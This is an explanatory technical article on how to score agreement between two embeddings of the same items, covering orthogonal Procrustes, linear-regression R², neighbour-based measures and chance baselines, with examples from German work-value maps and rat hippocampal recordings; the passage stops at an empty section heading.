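# Measuring agreement between two low-dimensional embeddings

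## What it means for two embeddings to agree

An embedding represents a collection of items as points in a space. It is a table of coordinates with one row per item and one column per dimension. The items may be documents, moments in a brain recording, radio signals or pictures that have passed through a neural network. Two or three dimensions are enough for a plot, and analysts often keep ten or twenty for further work. Researchers frequently have two embeddings, X and Y, of the same items and want to know how closely they agree.

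An experimenter trains an image classifier twice, with the same architecture and training pictures but a different random seed, so the two networks start from different weights. The experimenter then runs the same test pictures through both networks, records the activations of one layer for each picture (the outputs of the layer's units, often hundreds of numbers), and reduces them to two coordinates for a scatterplot. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) made such a pair of plots in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their axes were the first two principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They coloured each dot by its position in the first network's plot and used the same colours in the second. The colours fell into a similar arrangement, and they concluded that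 networks from different starting points develop similar large principal components.

It is hard to judge by eye whether two embeddings agree. Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*, cite earlier work explaining that if one plot is a rotated or shifted version of the other, the viewer has to undo that change mentally before comparing them. A numerical measure would be better, but the most obvious one, the difference between the two tables of coordinates, is useless.

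### Why the raw coordinates are no guide

Two embeddings can arrange items identically even when their coordinates correlate weakly. Suppose X places items a, b and c at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and Y places them at (10, 10), (10, 13) and (6, 10). Y is X after a quarter turn and a shift, so both triangles have sides of 3, 4 and 5. But no item has the same coordinates in both embeddings, and the first columns correlate at only 0.5 and the second columns at −0.5.

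Most methods make such choices arbitrarily. Principal component analysis finds axes but doesn't determine which direction along each axis is positive, so the software may return a component or its mirror image. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, give the example of an object's horizontal position in a scene, which could run from left to right or from right to left. Other methods use only distances. Ferrand, Decurninge and colleagues (2020), in *Triplet-Based Wireless Channel Charting*, turn a phone's radio measurements into a two-dimensional chart. They note that distances determine a chart only up to an isometry, meaning a shift, a rotation or a reflection. Scale can be arbitrary too. They set a constant in their training rule to 1, and another value would only enlarge or shrink the whole chart.

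For some models the freedom goes further. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study classifiers and language models that represent each input as a point and each label as a vector, then score the label by the dot product of the two. Doubling the first coordinate of every input and halving the first coordinate of every label leaves every score unchanged. More generally, any invertible linear change to the input points, including stretches and shears, can be offset by a matching change to the label vectors. Conversely, if two such models give identical output probabilities, and their points and label vectors spread through the whole space, their embeddings differ only by a linear map. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) contains a similar result for models that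 predict from learned embeddings, and recommends interpreting predictions and structural relationships rather than coordinate values.

Two steps make comparison possible. The first is pairing the points, so that row i of X and row i of Y stand for the same item. Shuffling the rows of one table destroys the comparison, but the order of the columns hardly matters because the numbering of a network's units is arbitrary. The second is centring, which subtracts each column's mean so that the middle of the point cloud sits at the origin. In the triangle example, centring subtracts (1, 1.33) from every row of X and (8.67, 11) from every row of Y, which removes the shift and leaves only the quarter turn. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) describes centring as preprocessing that lets a score disregard translation when it otherwise would not.

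### How much freedom to allow

In the triangle example, a rotation would remove the remaining difference between the embeddings. That rotation is an alignment map, a transformation that the analyst fits to bring one embedding onto the other before scoring them. A score is invariant to a change if making that change to an embedding doesn't alter the score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, observe that the family of maps the analyst chooses from when fitting usually determines which changes the score is invariant to.

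A score that is invariant to rotation cannot distinguish a rotated embedding from the original, even when the rotation matters. For example, Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark". If such an embedding is rotated, the axis loses that meaning.

The usual alignment maps can be ordered from least to most flexible. The last column counts the parameters a fit can adjust once both embeddings are centred, excluding the choice of whether to reflect.

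| Alignment map | Permitted changes | What survives | Free numbers in 2 and in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid motion | Shift, rotation, reflection | All distances and angles | 1 and 45 |
| Rigid motion with scaling | The same, plus one common enlargement or shrinkage | Angles and ratios of distances | 2 and 46 |
| Any linear map | The same, plus stretching and shearing | Straight lines and parallels | 4 and 100 |
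| Separate linear maps on both sides | Stretching and shearing of X and of Y | Straight lines and parallels, within each embedding | 4 and 100 for each embedding |

Orthogonal Procrustes distance belongs to the first two rows, linear-regression R² to the third and canonical correlation analysis to the fourth. The score can depend on whether one or both embeddings may be transformed. In a regression that predicts Y from X, stretching X has no effect, because the fitted coefficients shrink to compensate. Stretching Y along one axis does change the score, because that axis then accounts for more of the variance to be explained. If linear maps are allowed on both sides, neither stretch changes the score.

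Nelson and colleagues measured how much allowing more general maps improves the fit between real networks. For pairs of models with the same architecture and training data, they fitted maps from one model's activations to the other's and recorded the average error as a fraction of the diameter of the activation cloud. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 0.219 when the map could only reorder the coordinates, 0.150 with a rigid motion and scaling, and 0.131 with any linear map. For two ResNet-18 image networks, the errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. So a good part of the apparent disagreement was a difference in orientation. The smaller drop from rigid motion and scaling to any linear map is harder to interpret, because every rigid motion with scaling is also a linear map (after centring), so the best linear map can never do worse on the points used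 for fitting.

Researchers disagree about which transformations a measure of agreement should ignore. One argument for full linear invariance, which Kornblith and colleagues attribute to Raghu and colleagues, is that the next layer of a network could undo any linear change without altering the output. Kornblith and colleagues raise two main objections. First, when an embedding has at least as many dimensions as points, a score with this invariance is the same for practically any data. Similarly, in the plane, a linear map plus a shift can carry any triangle exactly onto any other, so all triangles would agree perfectly. With somewhat more points, the agreement is no longer perfect but is still inflated, so unrelated data can produce high correlations when there are few points and many dimensions. Second, the relative size of directions carries information. Large components recur from one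 network to the next, but in a linearly invariant score a match in the large components counts no more than a match in the tiny ones.

The first objection matters little for a scatterplot of thousands of points. The second still applies in full, because most of what a reader learns from a plot comes from distances on the page. Nielsen and colleagues still have a reason to tolerate linear changes, since their models' outputs are determined only up to such changes. They do not claim to have found the one right measure, and there probably isn't one.

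Some pairs of embeddings disagree even under the loosest maps in the table. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final embedding, so no later reduction could distort it. Two of the runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in the first run and between automobiles and horses in the second. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 whenever a linear map relates two embeddings, was 0.55.

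Two networks can have a low score of this kind and still make similar predictions. In a simulation, the same researchers built two models by permuting the clusters together with their label vectors, then gradually lengthened the label vectors. The gap between the models' output probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

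### Who is near whom

Trucks and automobiles stayed neighbours across runs of the CIFAR-10 networks. A single map fitted to all the points describes this kind of partial agreement poorly. Instead of fitting a map, the analyst can list each point's k nearest neighbours in X and in Y and compare the two lists. Nearest-neighbour overlap, trustworthiness and continuity all work this way.

These scores are invariant to shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling without any fitting, because none of those changes alters the order of a point's neighbours. X and Y can also have different numbers of dimensions. Stretching one axis, however, can change the order. For example, a point at (0, 0) with neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 2) is closer to the one at (1, 0), but tripling the horizontal axis moves that neighbour to (3, 0) and makes (0, 2) the nearest.

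The choice between a map and a neighbour list is largely a choice between global and local agreement. Suppose a street plan shows each house beside its true neighbours but has the districts in the wrong places. The plan agrees with the city locally but not globally, so a resident could use it to find the corner shop but would get lost crossing town. If the districts were in the right places but the houses were shuffled within each one, the plan would agree globally but not locally. It would still show that the harbour lies south of the station, but it couldn't be used to find a particular house.

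Gutiérrez-Bernal, Medel Cobaxin and Galindo González (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Quality Metric of Low-Dimensional Embeddings*, class Procrustes as a global measure and criticise it for missing local distortions. Procrustes can also be made local by fitting a separate map to each neighbourhood. In their tests, this local version correlated only very weakly with a measure based on neighbour ranks, so two local measures can also disagree.

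Ferrand and colleagues report both kinds of agreement for the same data. People walked outdoors with phones for a total of three hours, and several methods turned about 2.1 million radio measurements into two-dimensional charts without using the walkers' locations. The researchers then compared the charts with satellite positions. Two variants of their own method scored almost the same on trustworthiness, at 0.957 and 0.967. But after centring, rescaling and the best rotation or reflection, the remaining mean squared distance was 162.5 for one and 33.7 for the other. They attribute the difference to global shape.

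That reading may be too strong. Kruskal stress, another global measure, totals the errors in all pairwise distances. It was nearly equal for the two charts (0.205 and 0.194), and the researchers left the first chart out of their figure because it looked so much like the second. A comparison of two older methods shows a less dramatic difference but may be better evidence. UMAP, which builds its layout from neighbourhoods, beat multidimensional scaling, which fits all distances at once, on trustworthiness (0.951 to 0.843) but did worse on the remaining squared distance (87.7 against 79.2). UMAP also did better on Kruskal stress, so two global measures can rank the same methods differently.

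### Two embeddings, or one embedding and its source

The satellite positions gave Ferrand and colleagues something close to a ground truth. Two training runs have no such reference, because neither run is the correct one. Checking one embedding against the high-dimensional data it came from is a third task, and trustworthiness and continuity were originally tools for it. Atzberger and colleagues reuse them to compare pairs of two-dimensional layouts, which is possible because both scores depend only on the distances between points within each space, not on their positions.

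Two embeddings can each preserve most of the source's neighbourhoods and still disagree with each other. For example, a flat map made by cutting a globe along the Pacific and another made by cutting it along the Atlantic both keep most places beside their true neighbours, but they put the continents in a different order. Two embeddings can also match closely while both represent the source poorly, for instance because both have dropped the same third dimension.

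In the two-seed experiment, the reduction to two dimensions may also involve chance. Popular methods such as UMAP and t-SNE can start from random positions, and Atzberger and colleagues compare layouts that differ only in the seed for those positions. If two plots disagree, the networks may have learned different things, or the plotting method may have laid out similar activations differently. Reducing one network's activations twice, with different seeds, gives an idea of how much disagreement the plotting alone can cause.

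### What chance alone would give

A score of 0.6 may indicate strong agreement or none, depending on the chance baseline, which is the score expected when the two embeddings are unrelated. This baseline is often well above zero. For example, with 101 points and ten neighbours each, two unrelated neighbour lists share one point on average, an overlap of 0.1. If the analyst fits a map to align the embeddings, the baseline is higher for more flexible maps.

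A held-out score measures agreement on points that were not used to fit the alignment map. An analyst with 100 paired points might fit the map on 80 and score it on the other 20. A map that fit only noise in the first 80 will score badly on those 20.

In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the rows of Y so that each point of X gets a random partner, then repeats the whole procedure, including the fitting, perhaps 999 times. If the true pairing scores higher than every shuffle, a result this high would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. This assumes that every order of the rows was equally likely, which is reasonable for a set of test photographs but not for successive moments of a recording.

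## Orthogonal Procrustes: two maps of work values in Germany

Shortly after German reunification in 1990, employees in West and East Germany rated how important 13 features of working life were to them, such as a high income, a secure job or good chances of advancement. The ratings come from the German General Social Survey of 1991, according to the dataset's description in R Documentation, *Work values*. Borg and Mair (2022) use them in *A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations* to show how to compare two maps of the same items.

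Borg and Mair made one map for East Germany and one for West Germany by multidimensional scaling, which places two items close together when people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. They used the ordinal version, which tries to reproduce only the rank order of the dissimilarities, and started it from random positions. The two maps were hard to compare by eye, even with only 13 points each. Borg and Mair then took the West German map as the target and shifted, turned and resized the East German map to match it. They drew a line between each pair of corresponding points and judged the fitted maps to be quite similar.

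This doesn't mean that the two groups wanted the same things from work. *Arbeitswerte in Ost- und Westdeutschland* (1993) reports that, in the same survey, East Germans gave more importance than West Germans to material and social values, while the groups did not differ on cognitive values. The maps don't show such differences in level because they are based on correlations, which stay the same if everyone in a group rates an item one point higher. The article also compares the maps more loosely. In both, straight boundaries separate material, social and cognitive items into sectors, and distance from the centre separates rewards that depend on performance from those that don't. An item can move considerably within its sector without breaking that pattern, whereas a Procrustes fit counts every displacement.

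### The fit, step by step

Let X be the target and Y the embedding to be moved. The analyst looks for the rotation or reflection T, the scale factor s and the shift that make the sum of squared distances between paired points as small as possible. The method takes its name from Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to fit them to a bed. "Orthogonal" is the mathematical term for a matrix that only rotates or reflects. Peter Schönemann published an exact solution in 1966, so the fit needs no trial and error:

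1. Centre both embeddings.
2. Compute C = XᵀY. In two dimensions C is a 2 × 2 table. For each entry, the analyst multiplies a column of X by a column of Y, item by item, and adds up the products.
3. Take the singular value decomposition C = UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal matrices, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, none of them negative.
4. Set T = VUᵀ.
5. Set s = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / ‖Y‖², where ‖Y‖² is the sum of all the squared entries of the centred Y.
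6. Shift the result so that its mean coincides with the mean of the original X.

For the two triangles in the previous section, C has the rows (4, 6) and (−10.67, −4), and its singular values are 12.96 and 3.70. T is a quarter turn that undoes the one that separated the triangles. The singular values sum to 16.67, which equals ‖Y‖², so s is 1, and the fitted triangle matches the target exactly.

The rotation in step 4 is best because it minimises the sum of squared distances. For centred embeddings, this sum is ‖X‖² + s²‖Y‖² − 2s·tr(CT), where tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on T, so the best T maximises tr(CT). Replacing C by UΣVᵀ and moving U to the end, which leaves the trace unchanged, gives tr(ΣZ) with Z = VᵀTU. This equals σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where z₁₁ and z₂₂ are diagonal entries of Z. Z is orthogonal because it is a product of orthogonal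 matrices, so its columns have length 1 and none of its entries can exceed 1. The total therefore cannot exceed the sum of the singular values, and it reaches that sum when T = VUᵀ, which makes Z the identity matrix.

The two embeddings need not have the same number of dimensions. Borg and Mair suggest adding columns of zeros to the smaller one.

### One fit, several scores

Suppose that X and Y are centred and that the analyst has also rescaled each so that its squared entries sum to 1. The Procrustes correlation r is then simply σ₁ + σ₂ + …, and the other common scores follow from it:

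- The squared distance without a refitted scale is 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2 − 2r.
- With a free scale, the squared distance is 1 − 2sr + s². This is smallest at s = r, where it equals 1 − r².
- The angular distance is arccos r, the angle between the two tables if each is read as one long vector.

The middle formula explains why the fitted map often looks too small, which worries users of the method. Borg and Mair prove that the ratio of its size to the size of the target is exactly r, so the fitted map is smaller whenever the match is imperfect. Random errors displace points in all directions, and no uniform enlargement can undo that, but pulling the points towards the centre reduces the total error that remains. If the analyst instead fits the West German map to the East German one, the West German map shrinks by the same ratio relative to its target.

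Allowing reflections can make a large difference to r. If one triangle were a mirror image and the analyst allowed only rotations, the smaller singular value would be subtracted instead of added, and r would fall from 1 to (12.96 − 3.70)/16.67, or 0.56. Borg and Mair allow reflections because multidimensional scaling can return either mirror image. Someone checking a chart against a street plan might forbid them.

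Software packages differ in what they return and in whether they fit the scale. The Procrustes function in the R package smacof fits the scale, and its output includes the scale factor and r, which is labeled "shrinkage ratio" (R Documentation, *Procrustean Similarity Transformations*). The function procrustes_r2 in the Python library nidl fits a rotation or reflection and a shift but no scale, and returns the share of variance in Y that the moved X accounts for. If q is the size of X divided by the size of Y, this share is 2qr − q². A perfect copy of Y therefore scores 0.75 at half the size and 0 at twice the size. The score can also be negative, and it changes when X and Y are swapped.

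A paper that reports a "Procrustes distance of 0.5" therefore needs to define the distance, because r is 0.75 if the distance is 2 − 2r, 0.71 if it is 1 − r², and 0.88 if it is an angle in radians.

For a single pair of embeddings, r, 2 − 2r, 1 − r² and arccos r all contain the same information. The choice matters more when clustering dozens of embeddings, because many clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C must not exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If r is 0.87 between A and B, 0.87 between B and C, and 0.50 between A and C, the angles are 30°, 30° and 60°, which satisfy the inequality. With 1 − r as the distance, however, A and C are 0.50 apart, while the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.26, which violates it.

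Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) show in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that arccos r always satisfies the triangle inequality. They also checked whether 1 − r violates it in real data. Among 48 brain regions recorded in mice during a film clip, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. Among image networks, they found violations in 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs. For the mouse data, the two distances also produced different cluster trees that were about 85% similar.

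### What noise does to the scores

Borg and Mair tested how the scores respond to disagreement by building pairs of maps that differ by a known amount. They drew 100 random points in a disk for X and another 100 for a noise table E, then set Y = (1 − g)X + gE. At g = 0 the maps are identical, and at g = 1 they are unrelated. The table gives three of their eleven noise levels. The r and c columns are their results, and the columns between them follow from the formulas above.

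| Noise weight g | r | 2 − 2r | 1 − r² | arccos r | Congruence c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 8° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 45° | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 85° | 0.81 |

The last column is the congruence coefficient c, an older score that compares distances and needs no alignment map. The analyst lists the distances between all pairs of points in X, and likewise in Y. Then c is the sum of the products of matching distances, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. This is the formula for a correlation without subtracting the means. Since distances are never negative, c is always positive, and it is far above zero even for unrelated maps. In a repeat with 15,000 points and pure noise, r was 0.011 and c was 0.818.

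A short calculation gives almost the same figure. Two random points in a disk of radius 1 are 0.905 apart on average, and their average squared distance is 1. If the two maps are unrelated, the average product of matching distances is 0.905 × 0.905, so c is about 0.82. The value is this high for unrelated maps because most pairs of points in a disk are a moderate distance apart.

The usual rules of thumb for c don't allow for this. Mair, Groenen and De Leeuw (2022), in *smacof Version 2*, mention a convention from factor analysis that calls values from 0.85 to 0.94 "fairly similar" and treats factors as equal above 0.95, though they warn that c is generally high for maps of this kind. By that convention, Borg and Mair's half-noise maps would count as fairly similar at 0.89, and pure noise would miss the 0.85 cutoff by only 0.04. Another option is the alienation coefficient, √(1 − c²), which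 spreads out the high values of c. But it was only 0.58 for the unrelated maps of 100 points, where a reader might expect 1.

A high c can still accompany a good match. *smacof Version 2* maps 15 brain regions twice, once from responses to natural objects and once from responses to artificial ones. The two maps looked different until the software rotated one of them by about 146°. The congruence coefficient was 0.971, which might be inconclusive by itself because the baseline is high, but the fitted scale factor was 0.906, so r was also 0.906 if the maps were the same size before the fit. The software also lists the distance that remains between each region's two points after the fit. These distances were largest for four regions, including the visual area V4.

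The chance baseline of r is much lower than that of c, but it is above zero because the fit always picks the most favourable rotation. In Borg and Mair's simulations, pairs of random maps had an average r of 0.366 with 13 points (standard deviation 0.110) and 0.190 with 50 points (standard deviation 0.064). An r of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable for 13 points but almost five standard deviations above chance for 50. The section on few points and many dimensions gives a general formula. Borg and Mair recommend comparing every score with the results of fitting many random maps to each other.

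They don't do this for the German maps, where they show the overlaid plot but give no r. With 13 points, r would have to be about 0.6 to lie two standard deviations above the random average. A permutation test that shuffles the 13 labels would give a better baseline, since it keeps the shapes of the two maps. The documentation of the smacof function includes code for a comparison of this kind, but it starts the West German map from a solution computed on the East German data, which may pull the two maps towards the same arrangement before the comparison. Borg and Mair avoid this problem by using independent random starts.

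### Which points count most

For embeddings of equal size, r is a sum over items, where each item contributes the dot product of its position in X and its position in the rotated Y. An item twice as far from the centre as another in both maps therefore counts four times as much.

Suppose a map has 13 items, with four at the corners of a square, each at distance 1 from the centre, and nine evenly spaced on a ring at distance 0.1. If the nine inner items trade places in any way in the second map, r is still at least 0.95, even if all nine are in the wrong place. If only two neighbouring corner items trade places, r falls to 0.51.

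So r mainly measures whether the overall layout is the same. This suits a map like the German one, which is interpreted by each item's sector and distance from the centre. It is less suitable for checking which items are neighbours within a dense cluster, because shuffling the items inside the cluster barely changes r. A single outlier can also dominate both the rotation and the score. Plotting the distances between paired points, as Borg and Mair do, makes such cases visible.

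### When a stretched axis counts as disagreement

A Procrustes fit can enlarge a map uniformly but cannot stretch it along one axis, so a difference in proportions lowers r, though fairly mildly. For a round cloud in the plane, tripling one axis lowers r to 0.89, and flattening the cloud onto a line lowers it to 0.71. The simulation with equal parts signal and noise also gave 0.71, so an analyst can't tell from r alone whether the second map has lost one dimension completely or has moderate errors everywhere.

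Stretching should count as disagreement when people or programs use the distances. On the map of work values, distance stands for how weakly two ratings correlate, so a stretched map would imply different correlations. Counting it as disagreement is harder to justify when the relative scale of the axes is arbitrary. For example, an embedding might have one axis for an animal's position and another for its speed, and the data may not determine how many units of one equal a unit of the other. The outputs of the models that Nielsen and colleagues studied also don't determine the scale of each axis.

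Williams and colleagues define a family of distances that also includes intermediate cases, with a setting α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the distance is the ordinary Procrustes angle. Lower values first even out the variance of the different directions, and at α = 0 stretching and shearing do not affect the distance, as in canonical correlation analysis.

Search engines provide a practical test of whether proportions matter. A search system can store each document as a vector and rank documents by their dot products with the query's vector. Since each model's orientation is arbitrary, queries from one model don't work with documents from another. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, used Procrustes to connect such models. They tested every combination of query model and document model from a set of seven text models on three search tasks. For each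 combination, they fitted a rotation or reflection on 10,000 documents, without a shift or a change of scale, and applied it to the queries.

Searches across models failed almost completely without the alignment but worked with it. On two of the three tasks, an operator could substantially improve the results by switching to a stronger query model while keeping the old document vectors. These search results are a stricter test of the alignment than a high r on the fitted documents, because the queries were not used to fit it.

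The researchers then replaced the rotation with the best-fitting unrestricted linear map, which always matches the fitted documents at least as closely as the rotation does. The rotation still gave better search results, especially when the query model was the stronger of the two. They suggest that the unrestricted map distorts the stronger model's geometry and loses useful information. The unrestricted map sometimes helped when the query model was the weaker one.

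Maystre and colleagues found a similar pattern with film recommendations. They trained embeddings on six months of ratings, retrained them for later months, and aligned each new version with the first. Procrustes was better at finding similar films than the linear map and three methods that change the training. It also beat the linear map at predicting a film's genre with a classifier trained on the first version, but the three training methods did better than both.

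They also prove that a good rotation must exist when the dot products are similar enough. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the dot products in X and those in Y, and D the number of dimensions. After the best rotation or reflection, the mean squared distance between paired points is at most δ√(2D). This limit is 2δ in two dimensions and 32δ in 512 dimensions, so in 512 dimensions a δ of 0.01 guarantees only that the mean squared distance is at most 0.32. For comparison, two unit vectors at right angles have a squared distance of 2. No better guarantee is possible in general, because the researchers constructed embeddings that reach the limit. For the real text models, the mean squared distance was well below it.

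## Linear regression R²: embeddings of hippocampal activity from different rats

Maystre and colleagues found that a rotation often connected two text models better than an unrestricted linear map. An unrestricted map is easier to justify in neuroscience, because some methods for embedding brain recordings determine their output only up to a linear map. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) presented one such method, CEBRA, in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. They scored its consistency by using linear regression to predict one embedding from another.

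The main test used recordings from four rats that ran back and forth on a 1.6-metre track for water at each end. Probes picked up between 48 and 120 neurons per rat in the hippocampus, a brain region whose neurons respond to the animal's location. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes in 25-millisecond windows, and a neural network turned each stretch of ten windows into one point.

Each step of the network's contrastive training takes a reference moment, a partner and many other moments, and moves the reference's point towards the partner's and away from the others. In CEBRA-Time, the partner is a moment shortly afterwards, while in CEBRA-Behaviour it is a moment when the rat was at a nearby position and running in the same direction. Position and direction therefore influence a CEBRA-Behaviour embedding during training, although the trained network takes only spikes as input.

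### Pairing rats that never shared a moment

A regression needs paired points. Schneider and colleagues paired them by track position and running direction, because the same moment in two rats' sessions need not correspond to the same behaviour. They divided the track into 100 equal bins for each running direction and averaged each rat's points within each bin. They then rescaled the averages to length 1, the length of every CEBRA point in this test. If a bin was empty, they filled it from the two bins beside it. This gave each rat a table of 200 rows, with each row representing the same 1.6 centimetres of track and the same direction for every rat.

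They then predicted each rat's table from each of the others, which gives 12 ordered pairs, and averaged the results over ten training runs. To test repeatability separately, they compared each of ten runs of the same method with the other nine, which gives 90 comparisons. These counts overstate the evidence, since the 12 pairs come from only four rats and the 90 comparisons from ten runs.

Schneider and colleagues report these average scores between rats:

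| Method | Use of position and direction labels | Dimensions | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBRA-Behaviour | In training | 3, on a sphere | 0.943 |
| CEBRA-Time | None | 3, on a sphere | 0.771 |
| conv-pi-VAE with labels | In training and when embedding | 2 | 0.747 |
| t-SNE | None | 2 | 0.679 |
| autoLFADS | None | 2 | 0.642 |
| conv-pi-VAE without labels | In training | 2 | 0.531 |
| UMAP | None | 2 | 0.411 |

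Conv-pi-VAE is the researchers' improved version of an older method that models how latent variables produce spikes, and autoLFADS models firing rates over time. CEBRA-Behaviour scored significantly higher than every other method. According to the supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, the label-free CEBRA-Time did not differ significantly from t-SNE (p = 0.48), autoLFADS (p = 0.11) or conv-pi-VAE with labels (p = 0.999). With four rats, such a test could easily miss a real difference, so these results don't show that the methods are equally consistent.

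### The least-squares map

Let X be the source and Y the target, both centred. The analyst looks for the matrix B that makes ‖Y − XB‖², the sum of squared errors over all entries, as small as possible. If no column of X is a linear combination of the others, the solution is

B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

The score is the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖².

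Each column of Y gets its own regression on all the columns of X. Two CEBRA embeddings need three regressions with three slopes and an intercept each, or 12 fitted numbers for 200 rows, so the fit can match little of the noise. On the points used for fitting, R² lies between 0 and 1. On new points it can be negative, which means the predictions are worse than guessing the mean.

The formula above gives more weight to columns with more variance. Some software calculates R² for each column and takes the plain average. Suppose the target has two uncorrelated columns with variances 9 and 1, and the source predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all. The weighted score is 0.9 and the plain average is 0.5. If the analyst rotates the target by 45°, each new column has a variance of 5, of which the source explains 4.5, so both versions give 0.9. The plain average therefore depends on the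 arbitrary orientation of the target, which makes the weighted score the safer choice for embeddings.

### Why the direction of prediction matters

Let X be the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let Y be the same points with the second coordinate set to zero. X predicts Y perfectly, so R² is 1. Predicting X from Y gives an R² of 0.5, because Y predicts the first coordinate of X perfectly but explains none of the variance in the second. The Procrustes correlation is 0.71 whichever embedding is the target.

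A high score in one direction therefore shows only that the source contains whatever varies most in the target, and the source may contain much more. Checking whether two embeddings carry the same information requires both scores, and Schneider and colleagues show the full matrix of sources and targets. An average over the matrix can hide a difference between the two directions, because a pair with scores of 1 and 0.5 has the same mean as a pair with 0.75 both ways.

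A regression can undo any stretch of the source, so if Y keeps the second coordinate of the square but shrinks it a hundredfold, both scores are 1. Adding noise with the same variance as the shrunken coordinate to that coordinate lowers the score for predicting X to about 0.75, because Y then explains only half the variance of the second coordinate in X. The score for predicting Y stays above 0.99, because the noisy coordinate contributes almost none of Y's variance.

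### The case for ignoring linear differences

A method is identifiable up to a linear map if any two ideal solutions for the same data differ only by a linear map. For such a method, a measure of agreement that penalises stretches or shears would count arbitrary differences as disagreement. The supplement adapts a proof by Roeder, Metz and Kingma to show that CEBRA has this property under certain conditions.

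CEBRA scores a reference moment x and another moment y by the dot product f(x)·g(y), where f and g are the networks that embed them. Training rewards high scores for partners and low scores for other moments. Now take two runs, with networks f₁, g₁ and f₂, g₂:

1. At the lowest possible loss, the data determine f(x)·g(y) except for an amount that may depend on x but not on y.
2. Subtracting the scores of two moments y and y′ removes that amount, so f₁(x)·(g₁(y) − g₁(y′)) = f₂(x)·(g₂(y) − g₂(y′)).
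3. In d dimensions, choose d such pairs and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, L₁ and L₂. With f(x) written as a row, f₁(x)L₁ = f₂(x)L₂.
4. If L₁ has an inverse, f₁(x) = f₂(x)L₂L₁⁻¹.

The matrix L₂L₁⁻¹ does not depend on x, so a single linear map connects the two embeddings at every moment. L₁ has an inverse only if the embedded moments vary in all d directions, which is why the proof requires sufficiently varied data.

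For the rat embeddings, the same reasoning supports a stricter measure. One network embedded both moments, so f and g are the same, and every point has length 1. By step 1, the difference between the two runs' dot products can depend only on x. Swapping x and y doesn't change a dot product, so the difference can't depend on x either and must be a constant. That constant is zero, because every point's dot product with itself is 1 in both runs. If all dot products agree, the embeddings differ only by a rotation or reflection, and the Procrustes correlation would be 1. This assumes that both runs use the same temperature, a constant that scales the dot products. Nelson and colleagues also cite a guarantee up to rigid motion for contrastive models of this type, under an extra assumption about the data.

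Regression therefore ignores more differences between the embeddings than the theory requires here. It is still a reasonable common measure for several methods, because the guarantee for pi-VAE, the method behind conv-pi-VAE, allows any linear map plus a shift. The shift is also a reason to include an intercept. Newer methods still have guarantees of this kind. For example, *Extracting Governing Equations from Latent Dynamics via Multi-View Contrastive Learning* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) recovers both the path of a hidden system and the equations that govern it, again only up to a linear map and a shift.

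Another argument is practical and resembles the one about a network's next layer. If an invertible linear map connects two embeddings exactly, a linear regression on either one predicts a variable, such as a behaviour, equally well.

### When the guarantee fails

Schneider and colleagues describe t-SNE and UMAP as methods that often lack identifiability. Two of their embeddings may differ by a bend or a tear that no linear map can undo, even if both contain the same information. Suppose one embedding arranges the positions on a track evenly along a straight line and another arranges them around a circle. Each embedding determines the position exactly, except at the point where the circle closes. But linear regression from the line explains only 30% of the circle's variance, and regression from the circle explains only 61% of the line's. UMAP's score of 0.411 therefore doesn't establish that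 its embeddings of different rats contain different information. They may contain the same information in differently curved shapes, and a neighbour-based score would be more likely to detect that.

Without a guarantee, a high R² is also harder to interpret, because the regression may have removed a meaningful difference in stretch between the embeddings. Reporting a Procrustes score alongside R² would show how much of the agreement depends on stretching.

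Even for CEBRA, the guarantee assumes training to full convergence and, for different rats, the same distribution of latent variables in each animal. It also assumes that the recorded activity determines those variables completely, which is doubtful for 48 neurons and a quarter of a second of spikes. Nelson and colleagues therefore define a looser property, near-identifiability, in which a permitted map brings two runs within a fixed error of each other at practically every input. R² does not limit individual errors in this way. An R² of 0.943 over 200 bins would be possible if the regression fitted about 189 bins perfectly and did no better than the overall mean for the other 11, perhaps all at one end of the track.

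Nelson and colleagues distinguish agreement between runs, which they call statistical identifiability, from recovery of the true latent variables, which they call structural identifiability. Schneider and colleagues tested recovery separately with simulated data, in which a known two-dimensional variable determined the firing of 100 artificial neurons. They regressed the true variable on each method's embedding, and CEBRA-Behaviour scored significantly higher than pi-VAE, t-SNE and UMAP. This test isn't possible with the rat data because nobody knows the true latent variables of the hippocampus.

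### What could raise the score

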